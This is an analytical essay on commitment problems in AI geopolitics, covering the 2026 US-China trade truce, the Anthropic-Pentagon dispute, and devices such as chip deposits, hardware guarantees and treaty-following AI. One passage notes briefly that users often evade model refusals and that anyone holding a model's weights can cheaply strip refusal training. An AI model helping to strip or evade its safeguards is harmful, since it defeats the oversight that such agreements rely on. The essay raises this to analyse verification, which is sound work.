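A week later the United States and China were in dispute again. The US Commerce Department tightened Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips in overseas data centres days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and a new chip restriction took effect on the day of the meeting. China's commerce ministry said the measures violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. Even so, on November 24 it extended the suspension of the minerals ban.

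Washington proposed the 20 per cent tariff the following day and warned that the rate could double if trade talks collapsed. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, argued that China understood there would be some tariffs and that these were within that understanding, according to The New Indian Express' *China says reserves right to take 'measures' after new US tariffs*. China's commerce ministry called the tariffs a violation of world trade rules and reserved the right to respond. But its spokesman noted that the proposal exempted the $30 billion of goods covered by the September arrangement, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026).

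By then the two sides had a mixed record. The next table draws on Xinhua, NDTV Profit, The Straits Times and *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

| Promise | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Both keep the listed measures suspended | Kept |
| China buys American soybeans | On track for 2026 |
| China buys at least $17 billion of other farm goods a year | $3.9 billion in the first seven months of 2026 |
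| China eases exports of rare earths | Shipments far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025 |
| Both cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods | Not yet in effect |
| The United States respects the leaders' understandings on technology, as China describes them | Broken, according to China |

Both sides have kept their promises to suspend tariffs and export bans more reliably than their promises to buy goods or grant licences. A government can see at once whether the other has restored a tariff or an export ban, and can respond in kind. Delays in purchases or licensing are harder to prove and easier to excuse. China made its pledge to buy farm goods only in May, so the seven-month figure understates what it could have bought by July if it had started in January, but $3.9 billion is still less than a quarter of the amount for a full year.

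### Leverage or trust?

The two governments renewed the truce for two months and kept every suspended measure ready for use. Crowell & Moring warns exporters that the Commerce Department can reinstate the Affiliates Rule without further notice. If trust had sustained the truce, the governments would probably have repealed some of these measures or agreed on a longer term after a year of compliance.

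China also seems to keep leverage by fulfilling its promises in stages. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp*, said the Chinese had learned to carry out their side of a promise step by step. A state trailing in AI could close its data centres in the same way. The United States keeps leverage through the threat of tariffs. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, told Business Standard that Washington was using the prospect of higher tariffs to secure mineral shipments and purchases of farm goods.

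The truce did not unravel, although in theory an agreement with a known last day should. This is probably because neither government thought of the original deadline, November 10, as the end. Each could still hurt the other afterward, so the deadline was only a date for renegotiation.

Responding quickly also helps. Suppose the stronger side values next year 0.6 times as much as this year. In the unequal game used earlier, an equal split needs a discount factor of 0.75, so it would fail if the injured side could respond only once a year. If it can respond every two months, the discount factor for each round is about 0.92, and the same split can last. Washington and Beijing can respond within days. But businesses can't plan around two-month terms, and each renewal gives both sides a chance to ask for more.

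Neither government responded to every breach, though, as simple retaliation would have required. China did not restore its minerals ban over the chip restrictions, and the United States did not abandon the truce over farm purchases. Both behaved more like the volunteers in the experiment by Fudenberg and his colleagues, who let a first defection pass when cooperation was worth saving. China had another reason to wait, because it could no longer bargain with a threat once it had carried it out. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, argued in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China should hold off on reimposing rare-earth controls because they would destroy the truce.

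She attributes China's patience mainly to Trump, whom she describes as Xi's best option because the pressure for tighter controls comes from other parts of the administration. Congress may add to that pressure when its new members take office in January. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. But Trump has two years left in office and China can't know what his successor will want, so both sides can foresee a type shift problem.

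The leaders' rapport may well have helped with the timing of the November extension, but it did not prevent the chip restrictions. Neither did the chip companies that lose sales because of them, including Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, openly opposes strict controls. Mutual leverage explains more of the record than friendship does, but we can't test this against the same year with two governments that trusted each other. Outside observers would also struggle to distinguish fear of another costly trade war from a calculated response to leverage.

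This kind of truce gives each side a reason to become less dependent on the other. American officials are urging other economies to find mineral supplies outside China. Trump has acknowledged that China will develop its own advanced chips if the United States refuses to sell them, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The country that replaces the other's supplies first will lose less if the truce breaks down, so it will be harder to hold to any terms, as in the unequal game. The truce is therefore probably safest if both countries reduce their dependence at about the same speed.

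### The dialogue on AI

Under the September agreement, the two countries will also hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and open a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would next meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) called them an AI dialogue and put the next round in November. China's commerce ministry counts a session during the September trade talks as the first, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

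On November 10 Bessent said that the United States and China were setting up the incident channel and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen nine days later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's later statement that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government appears to have announced a separate November round of the dialogue by November 26, although officials may have held one without publicity.

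The incident channel needs less trust than the trade truce. A state that learns early about a runaway system in the other country can protect itself, and the state that warns it avoids being mistaken for an attacker, so neither gains by closing the channel. But a state may be tempted to stay silent, because a warning reveals that it has lost control of a system and may also reveal what its systems can do. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would call for the channel or what each side would have to report. Until the two governments settle that, a state that stays silent has not clearly broken its commitment.

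The promise about military decisions is harder to check. An outsider who sees a drone strike can't tell whether a person approved the target, or whether that person took only two seconds to accept a machine's recommendation. The promise goes further than Xi and President Biden's November 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side seems to have made any of its trade measures conditional on the other keeping the promise.

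Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States and China could work together on safeguards, but he also said, "Whoever wins SI wins", which describes a contest that ends when one side wins. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. As in the RAND models, this combination can work if both governments fear an accident enough.

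### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the government is the stronger party because it writes the law and has a huge budget, but it was already using Anthropic's model, Claude, on the Pentagon's classified networks. Early in 2026, the Pentagon asked its AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their systems. Anthropic would not drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

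Negotiations broke down at the end of February. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts military contractors' use of its products in defence work. The designation threatened Anthropic far more than losing the Pentagon contract did, because it affected the company's commercial customers.

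The Pentagon argued that elected governments, not companies, decide how the armed forces operate. It said it had no plans for either use, that existing law and military policy already governed both, and that commanders could not depend on a supplier that might object during an operation. Anthropic replied that the law had not kept up with the technology. An agency can legally buy scattered records of a person's movements and contacts, and a capable model can assemble them into a detailed picture of that person's life. Anthropic also considered current models too unreliable to choose targets alone. It objected that the government had threatened both to call its product a security risk and to force the company to supply it because it was essential.

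Each side was asking the other to rely on its future restraint. If the Pentagon really had no plans for the two uses, a written limit would have constrained it little at the time, but it would have bound later commanders in situations that nobody could predict. Anthropic worried that an assurance from current officials would not bind their successors, and that it might never learn of a breach on a classified network. Both sides faced a commitment problem that would have existed even if each had believed everything the other said about its present intentions.

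OpenAI changed the bargaining between Anthropic and the Pentagon by announcing its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the breakdown in their talks. Suppose Claude is worth 10 to the Pentagon, a rival's model is worth 8, and the disruption of switching takes away 3. Dropping Claude would then leave the Pentagon 5 worse off, so it should accept any limits that reduce Claude's value by less than that. Once it has switched, returning to Claude would gain it 2 but might take away another 3, so Anthropic could give up all its limits and still not win the contract back. A supplier in this position has the most leverage before its customer starts switching, and loses that leverage over a six-month phase-out.

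The Pentagon could have let the contract end, and the numbers don't explain why it went as far as the designation. It may have reasoned like Kreps and Wilson's monopolist, which fights one competitor to discourage the next. A supplier that sees Anthropic punished may be slower to ask for limits of its own. But the deterrent was incomplete. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, though it accepted the lawful-use standard and relied partly on technical safeguards it would run itself. It also publicly opposed Anthropic's designation.

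Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other statute. Rulings on August 27 and September 25 also conflicted, and a request for rehearing followed on October 13. The courts gave Anthropic, the weaker party, a protection that weak states lack against strong ones. But courts can't make generals trust a supplier or buy from it, even if they set aside a designation, and every month of litigation gave the Pentagon more time to get used to other models.

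On October 27 Anthropic reached an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys technology for civilian agencies, but Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon continued. A civilian agency that wants help with paperwork has no use for autonomous weapons, so the disputed limits barely affect it, and it can cooperate while another department is still in court. Most theories of bargaining treat a government as a single player, so they would have been a poor guide to this outcome.

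Civilian sales under the partial settlement make it easier for Anthropic to wait out its dispute with the Pentagon. They also make it harder for the Pentagon to argue that the company is a risk, since other parts of the government are buying from it. The Pentagon can answer that weapons and payroll need different levels of assurance. Still, the agreement depends on the goodwill of an administration that had ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products eight months earlier.

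### Dealings between rival developers

Rival developers can also reciprocate without a contract. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development and committed his company to letting independent evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment. Anthropic made its commitment without waiting for its rivals to respond, much as Osgood recommended for rival states.

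Unlike an ordinary pledge to cooperate, a pledge to match removes the other side's temptation to exploit it. If A knows that B will copy its move, A can get only 3 for mutual cooperation or 1 for mutual defection in the basic table, so it cooperates. But B moves second, and once A has cooperated, B can still get 5 instead of 3 by breaking its pledge. Anthropic therefore relied on OpenAI's concern for its public reputation, as the signatories of the White House accord did later that month.

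The temptation is smaller than it looks in the table, because embedded evaluators mainly expose the company that admits them. If OpenAI failed to follow, Anthropic would bear some expense and embarrassment but would not have given it a lead. A pledge to delay a new model would be a much harder test, since a company that broke it could take its rival's customers within weeks. The two companies may have started with openness because matching it is fairly safe.

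By contrast, OpenAI moved to stop supplying Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool that lets users choose among models from several developers. SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bought Cursor in 2026. On August 28, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed November 12 as the date. Its sales to Cursor would now help a direct competitor whose founder had been fighting OpenAI in court since 2024. OpenAI had not accused Cursor of becoming a less reliable customer.

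OpenAI gave up sales and exposure to many programmers. Cursor lost one of its best-known suppliers, but it could offer models from other developers and from its new owner, so OpenAI could hurt it without putting it out of business. The 76 days between the announcement and the proposed date also gave Cursor's customers time to adjust. Such notice limits the damage when a supply agreement ends, which matters most to the party that depends on it, but it doesn't make the agreement more durable.

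A similar case from 2025 suggests that ownership matters more than past conduct in these dealings. In June, Anthropic sharply reduced access to its models for Windsurf, another coding tool, with less than a week's notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. The purchase fell through in July, Cognition bought Windsurf instead, and Anthropic restored its access. Windsurf did not have to apologise or build up a record of good behaviour first, because Anthropic's concern had been the expected buyer.

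A developer that depends on a rival's models can therefore lose access to them when it is sold, even if it has done nothing wrong. It could ask for a contract that survives a change of owner, but the supplier has little reason to offer one, since the buyer might be the competitor it fears most. Keeping several suppliers is more practical. Cursor had several, but a laboratory that had stopped its own research in return for access to a single rival's models would have no other source.

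## Can a likely winner bind itself in advance?

A company that gives up its own research for access to a rival's models would be safer if the rival, in turn, gave up the freedom to change its mind. Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could give up that freedom before it has a decisive advantage. They use a small game to work out which of these ways could reassure a rival that can still attack.

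### Which signals can reassure a rival?

The leader in the game is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It first chooses whether to send a costly signal of restraint. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and then either exploits it or leaves the rival alone.

Suppose an aggressive leader gains 10 by exploiting its advantage, a restrained leader gains nothing by doing so, and the rival loses 12 if it is exploited. Each side loses 3 in a war. If the rival waits and the leader leaves it alone, both get 0. The rival therefore attacks only if it thinks exploitation is more than 25 per cent likely (3 divided by 12). If it puts the chance at 40 per cent, it expects to lose 4.8 by waiting, so it attacks even if the leader is in fact restrained.

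The leader might try to prove its good intentions with a sunk cost, which it pays at once and never gets back. Suppose it spends 2 on an aid programme. A restrained leader would pay this to avoid losing 3 in a war. But an aggressive leader would pay it too, because it could then exploit its advantage and end with 8 instead of −3. The rival therefore learns nothing from the payment. Spending more doesn't help, because an aggressive leader gains more from being left in peace and would pay up to 13, while a restrained one would pay no more than 3. Later costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, fail for the same reason if the leader pays them regardless of how it behaves.

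A leader can bind itself by accepting a penalty that applies only if it exploits its advantage. A penalty of 6 is too small, because an aggressive leader still gains 4 by exploiting. A penalty of 10 or more leaves it no gain. Both types of leader then accept the penalty and leave the rival alone, so the rival no longer needs to find out which type it faces.

| Leader's signal | Aggressive leader's best result if the rival waits | Rival's expected loss from waiting | Rival's best choice |
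|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4.8 | Attack |
| Sunk cost of 2 | 8 | 4.8 | Attack |
| Penalty of 6 for exploitation | 4 | 4.8 | Attack |
| Penalty of 10 for exploitation | 0 | 0 | Wait |

The required penalty is larger if an aggressive leader fears that its rival will catch up. If the leader would lose 2 by leaving its advantage unused, the penalty has to be 12. If it would lose 4, which is more than it would lose in a war, no penalty keeps the peace. When the penalty is below 13, the aggressive leader signs and exploits its advantage anyway. When the penalty is above 13, it refuses to sign, which reveals that it is aggressive, and the rival attacks. Patell and Guest find that this is the only case in which a penalty separates the two types of leader.

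But the rival doesn't need to be certain that a safeguard will work. Suppose it sees a 60 per cent chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, and a 60 per cent chance that the leader would then want to use it. The risk of exploitation is then 36 per cent, which we can suppose is enough for the rival to attack. A safeguard with only a 40 per cent chance of stopping the leader would cut the risk to about 22 per cent, and the rival might then wait. Because even a safeguard that will probably fail can prevent a war, Patell and Guest recommend layering several weak ones. But multiplying their effects together assumes that they fail independently, and a leader able to defeat one may be able to defeat them all.

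### Deposits in a third country

The simplest penalty is a deposit, held by an independent third party, that the leader forfeits if it breaks its promise. If the third party has to return the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive leader can wait until then and attack. At best, the rival gains some years to catch up or negotiate.

Patell and Guest suggest a deposit of AI chips instead of money. The leader would house many of its chips in a country it doesn't control, and use them remotely for as long as it kept its word. If it broke its word, the host could seize or destroy them. The leader could leave the chips there indefinitely because it would lose little by doing so.

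Chips held abroad as a deposit would wear out and newer ones would overtake them, so the leader would have to keep replacing them, and it could stop doing so before a breach. Requiring the leader to keep a fixed share of its computing power abroad would help, and the deposit would then grow as the leader did. Without a rule like this, the power shift problem would soon make the deposit too small to matter. Patell and Guest also mention assets that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, but it is hard to believe that the threat of losing them would deter a government ready to destroy another state.

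An aggressive leader might also take the chips back by force. If the host can destroy them as soon as it notices an attack on the rival, the leader has to strike both countries at once, which is harder. But the host might be too frightened to destroy them. The host might also threaten to seize the chips over an unrelated quarrel, so a leader would probably want to divide them among several hosts.

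Michel Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that a forfeited deposit might go to the rival. That would compensate the rival for a breach, but it would also give the rival a reason to fake one. Destroying the deposit would remove that reason but leave a wronged rival without compensation.

### Making a first strike harder

An active shield is a weapon whose design prevents or limits its use for attack. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. One version could fire only after its sensors had confirmed an attack on its owner. A leader whose only weapons were of this kind could defend itself but not strike first.

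A weapon that unlocks only during an attack has to detect whether one is under way, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. Its owner might fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep it locked. Each side would also argue in the negotiations for whatever test it privately knew how to beat. A weapon that switches itself off inside a rival's borders poses an easier problem, since it only has to detect its own location. Patell and Guest give the example of an American Minuteman missile that disables itself on entering the rival's airspace.

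The rival would also have to know that the shields made up most of the leader's arsenal, that nobody had removed their restrictions and that the leader was not building ordinary weapons elsewhere. Existing locks on nuclear weapons show that the engineering is feasible, but a lock that stops a rogue officer from firing a weapon doesn't stop the state that owns the weapon and holds the codes.

Under automatic degradation, the leader's weapons would work normally, but a first strike would trigger the loss of something valuable. For instance, a switch might cut the power to its military data centres. The main attraction is that the leader's government could not waive the penalty, but it could not cancel a false alarm either. Suppose the penalty does 10 units of harm and the chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent a year. A restrained leader that would otherwise face a war doing 3 units of harm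 should accept the switch only while the total chance of a false alarm stays below 30 per cent. The total passes 30 per cent in the seventh year. A temporary loss would make mistakes less serious, but it would also deter less. The leader could also build new systems that the switch did not cover.

A government can also make a first strike harder by requiring more people to approve it. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could demand a say before the United States used force against another state. But such a law might not cover an attack by AI systems if it used the wording of a 2014 bill, which defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. An AI attack might involve no soldiers and take only hours. The rules on covert action also have exceptions that could keep most of Congress uninformed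 indefinitely. The Trump administration maintained that it did not need congressional approval for its 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, so a rival might doubt that a new law would restrain a determined president.

### What Iran's experience shows about automatic penalties

The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's nuclear work in exchange for relief from sanctions, which could return without a vote. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, any participant could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". The old UN sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. Because the sanctions returned by default, Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran, and any permanent member could end the relief by vetoing the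 resolution.

The automatic penalty applied only to Iran. In May 2018 the United States left the agreement and restored its own sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. The United States forfeited no deposit and faced no UN sanctions. As the weaker party, Iran had one main remedy, which was to stop keeping its own promises. It began to do so a year later, and this gave the other participants grounds to trigger the automatic return of UN sanctions.

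France, Germany and the United Kingdom began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on September 27. By then, the threat of restoring them was much weaker, because America's withdrawal from the nuclear deal had already removed most of the sanctions relief that Iran stood to lose.

Russia and China say that the sanctions never legally returned. Russia argues that the United States and the three European countries lost the right to trigger them by breaking the agreement themselves. The two governments have obstructed the committee that oversees the sanctions and vetoed an American proposal to keep a panel of experts monitoring them, with 11 votes in favor and 2 against, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*. That article describes the sanctions as still in effect. Kossaify (2026)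 reported in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that the committee had stopped functioning by September 2026. Massoud (2026) reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* that by October the United States was asking for a new body to do the monitoring. The sanctions came back without a vote, but enforcing them still depends on states inspecting cargoes and freezing accounts, which any state can decline to do.

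The dispute has also made the penalty difficult to lift, because relief depends on the same divided Council. When the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June 2026 to end three months of war, it was unclear how anyone could legally deliver the economic relief Tehran wanted, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal as ‘snapback’ divide clouds path* (2026).

An AI agreement could avoid some of these faults, because a host country that already holds the leader's chips can switch them off without anyone else's help. But a symmetrical agreement would require the stronger party to hand over something comparable in advance, and the United States might well have refused to sign the 2015 agreement on those terms.

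### Chips that check or refuse

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would give each AI chip a second processor that checks what the chip is doing. This processor would sit in a sealed casing that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe two uses in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Under a verification agreement, the processor confirms to outsiders what the chip has been doing, for example that it has not helped train a model above a certain size. Under a ruleset agreement, the processor blocks forbidden computations, and the rules change only if most or all member states sign an update.

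Rivals would first have to trust the hardware. Two hostile blocs could each supply a processor for every chip, and the chip would lock if the two processors gave different answers. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of a thousand fakes. FlexHEGs don't yet exist in this form, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that developing them could take several years. Even then, states would have to keep track of the unprotected chips already in use.

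Aarne and Petrie also work out when two states would stick to an agreement that limited AI development. They give the agreement a value of 1 to each side. A state that breaks it restarts the race, which ends in a catastrophe for both with probability *d*. If there is no catastrophe, the state that broke the agreement wins with probability *p* and gets *W*. Losing is worth 0. Breaking the agreement therefore pays only if

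*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* > 1

| Value of winning (*W*) | Chance of catastrophe in a race (*d*) | Chance of winning above which a breach pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

Aarne and Petrie consider the values in the top row reasonable. With those values, a state would break the agreement only if its odds of winning were at least about three to one. With the values in the bottom row, it would break the agreement even without a head start, since an even race gives it a 50 per cent chance of winning. The result depends heavily on how much governments value dominance, which nobody has measured.

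The model also treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in the top row would fall from 74 to 68 per cent.

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verifies is probably stronger than one that enforces rules, even though any member can walk out at once. The other side would see this immediately and could do the same, so leaving first brings only a small head start. In a ruleset agreement, a state that secretly finds a way round the rules can ignore them while its rivals' chips remain restricted. It could even withhold its signature from the update that would lift those restrictions.

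Verification alone becomes unstable if a state could break the rules at scale and win, or cause a disaster, before anyone else responded. Rules built into the chips would then be safer. Aarne and Petrie point out that with almost continuous monitoring, a breach might have to be decisive within hours, which they don't find plausible at present. The danger would grow if AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly. Any collapse of a verification-only agreement would also be abrupt, because every member would still have its full stock of unrestricted chips and could turn them to forbidden work the same day.

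The argument for verification also depends on the other side being able to respond in kind to a violation. A trailing state that has closed its data centres may be unable to respond even if it can see exactly how the leader is breaking the agreement. Such a state has a stronger reason to prefer built-in rules, provided that they can't be changed without its signature.

A leader may see little reason to sign either kind. In the top row, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects 1.08 from a race, slightly more than the 1 it would get from an equal agreement. The trailing state could close that gap by accepting a little less than an equal share.

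The two sides may also want different guarantees. The leader would rather promise to respect its rivals' sovereignty than share its technology or slow down. The trailing state may prefer a guarantee that the balance of power will stay roughly as it is, because a promise about sovereignty has to cover weapons nobody has thought of yet. By the time those weapons appear, the trailing state could be too far behind to object.

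### AI systems that refuse to break a treaty

A leader could also train its AI systems to refuse orders that would break an agreement. Developers already train models to follow written specifications for their behavior. Patell and Guest suggest adding a rule against helping to violate another state's sovereignty, and compare this to proposals for treaty-following AI. A president who ordered an attack would then need help from AI systems trained to refuse.

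Developers can't yet train models to refuse reliably, and users often find ways round the restrictions. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also undo its refusal training at little cost. A rival would have to know that the model in use was the one it had tested, and that nobody had altered it since.

Even an obedient model would need someone to interpret the treaty, and governments can disagree about what a treaty means as widely as Russia and Ukraine do about the Budapest Memorandum. A model that followed its own government's interpretation would offer a rival little protection, so the parties would have to agree in advance on a court or panel whose rulings the model had to follow.

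A restriction on one model may not carry over to what that model produces. A system that won't plan an attack could still do research that leads to a new weapon, or help build a successor without the restriction. The leader could forbid it from helping unless the successor had the same restriction. But a restriction that no later developer could remove would prevent developers from correcting a model whose goals turn out to be wrong, as well as from cheating.

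For almost any of these devices, rivals would have to check two claims: that the leader's known systems obey the restrictions, and that it has no secret systems that don't. Testing can support the first claim, although developers may resist because tests can reveal how a model works. Checking the second may require inspectors to account for most of the large computing facilities in the country. Suppose the two claims are independent and inspectors are 90 per cent sure of each. There is then a 19 per cent chance that at least one is false. The rival in the signalling game could accept that risk even if it were certain that the leader was aggressive, but a rival that could accept only a 10 per cent risk would also need some confidence in the leader's intentions.

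### Bargains before anyone knows who will win

A likely winner has less reason to bind itself than a party that might still lose. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some good bargains are possible only while the outcome is uncertain, for the same reason that nobody can insure a house after it has burned down. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

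In the paper's main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Whichever gains a decisive advantage will control 10,000, and the other will be left with 1. Each government values every tenfold increase in resources equally, so going from 100 to 1,000 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. A government with an even chance of winning would therefore value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to take 5,000 each would give both governments fifty times that amount.

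The same calculation gives the range of possible bargains when one side is ahead.

| Leader's chance of winning outright | Least the leader would accept | Most the other side could get |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,900 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 6,019 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 3,690 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 880 |

An equal split remains possible until one side's chance of winning passes about 92 per cent. Even a leader 99 per cent sure of victory would give up almost a tenth of everything to be safe. But the trailing side's best possible terms get steadily worse as the leader's chance of winning rises, so waiting hurts the trailing side.

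All of this depends on how governments value resources. If they valued each additional unit as much as the last, both sides in an even contest would demand slightly more than half, so no bargain would be possible. Governments may also want to do better than their rivals for its own sake.

The winner would later have to hand over 5,000 units that it could keep. On the same valuation, keeping everything would be worth only about 8 per cent more to it than keeping half, so it would do better to honour the agreement if breaking it carried an 8 per cent risk of ending up with a single unit. A later government that valued every unit equally would break the agreement unless that risk reached about 50 per cent. The type shift problem therefore threatens this bargain as it does other promises.

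Forethought considers several ways to enforce the bargain. The two countries could grow at the same pace, each ready to retaliate if the other pulled ahead. They could deliberately stay vulnerable to each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences by treaty in 1972. (The United States withdrew in 2002, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.) Each could give an AI system the power to punish its own country for breaking the agreement. They could also build a joint military force under AI systems that served the agreement instead of either government, or merge so many functions that neither could easily act alone.

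Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not. The joint force looks best in theory, since it would be the guarantor that Walter found important in civil wars. But it would also be the strongest army in the world, and both governments would have to trust software they could not safely test in advance. A country could build decisive technology in secret under any of these schemes.

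Individuals and companies can ask courts to enforce their agreements. Forethought describes two people who disagree about how much they would value great wealth after artificial general intelligence. The more cautious one could give up part of a possible fortune in return for a guaranteed minimum. People could also trade influence, for example by agreeing to support each other's political causes depending on how events turn out. An arbitrator, perhaps an AI system that both trusted, could decide which outcome had occurred. But most of the wealth doesn't exist yet, so an escrow account can't hold it, and courts in many countries won't enforce a promise to hand over income from a source that may never arise.

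Two AI developers could more simply buy shares in each other. Shares are a present claim on future profits, so company law would give the loser part of the winner's gains. The winner might still dilute the loser's stake by issuing new shares, or move the profits elsewhere, so the contract would have to forbid both. Competition authorities might also object.

### Sharing benefits before and after deployment

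Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which changes it. Giving China money or monitored access to American models would normally be benefit-sharing, while giving it a copy of the most advanced model, or a veto over how the United States uses that model, would be power-sharing. He doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to stop developing advanced AI, because the United States could later break the agreement and keep the technology to itself.

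A promise of benefits needs to be more credible if the leader can take them back. The leader can't easily reverse a cash payment or take back a power grid it has built, but it can cut off access to a model in a moment. A copy of the model that can't be recalled would be safer for the recipient, but leaders will be least willing to give that because nobody could control it afterwards. Justen suggests small, reversible steps, with China at first halting its programme without dismantling it. China could then enforce the agreement itself by restarting the programme.

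An agreement could also require the leader to share each new model before deploying it. In Aarne and Petrie's version, the leader's chips would not run a new model until certain other countries had received it on their own secure chips. Those countries could use it privately and keep it if relations worsened, but they could not copy it or remove its safeguards. Aarne and Petrie think this would be hard to build without a trusted third party to handle the exchange. A simpler agreement would leave the sharing to ordinary diplomacy and let the leader charge a market price.

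| Bargain | Who would enforce it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| States divide future resources | Each state by retaliating, or a joint force | One state becomes too strong to punish |
| Leader pays cash or builds infrastructure | Nobody, once it has delivered | It stops making later payments |
| Leader gives access to its models | Recipient, by resuming its own research | Recipient can no longer catch up |
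| Leader shares each model before deployment | Chips or a third party | Leader uses a secret model |
| Individuals trade future wealth | Courts or arbitrators | Courts refuse to recognise the contract |
| Companies hold each other's shares | Courts | Winner dilutes the shares or moves its profits |

Offers like these can backfire. A state that expects payment for slowing down may speed up first so that it has more to sell. Justen also warns that a very generous offer could convince other governments that AI matters more than they had realised, and so intensify the race.

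### Threats, vetoes and bad terms

Binding devices can also make threats believable. If one side in the signalling game threatened to start a war unless the other paid it 2.5, nobody would believe the threat, because it would lose 3 by carrying it out, more than the payment was worth. But if the threatening side handed the decision to an automatic system that it could not switch off, the other side would do better to pay.

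Both sides could bind themselves this way. If only one does, it gains 2.5 and the other loses 2.5. If both do, neither can give way and both lose 3. Each does better by binding itself unless it thinks the other is more than 83 per cent likely to have done so. If neither can see what the other has done and both bind themselves with that probability, they end up at war 69 per cent of the time. If each can see what the other has done, whichever side binds itself first wins. Both then have a reason to hurry, and a government in a hurry may give control of its weapons to a system it has barely tested.

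Some commitment devices carry a much greater risk of extortion than others. A weapon that can't strike first is no use for extortion, and neither is a deposit that its owner loses by attacking. The AI systems that Forethought suggests for automatic retaliation could be used either to enforce an agreement or to extort, since the same software could punish a breach or a refusal to pay.

Patell and Guest worry that if the United States could make binding promises, rivals might coerce it into promising much more than respect for their sovereignty. They suggest developing mechanisms that work only for reasonable demands.

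A shared system of rules gives its members another kind of leverage. If the rules in AI chips expire unless every member signs a renewal, any member can threaten to shut down the industry. If a majority of three members is enough, two can combine against the third. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage because it could force a leader to share its gains or take more care over safety. They also suggest a fallback ruleset that would always allow small computations, so that a dispute could not stop all computing.

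A binding agreement may also have bad terms. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the country's state-owned wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and had no experience with share markets, so they sold their vouchers for very little, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought fears that people could give away future resources just as carelessly, before they understood what those resources were worth. A government that traded away its country's future resources would also be deciding for citizens who had never agreed to it.

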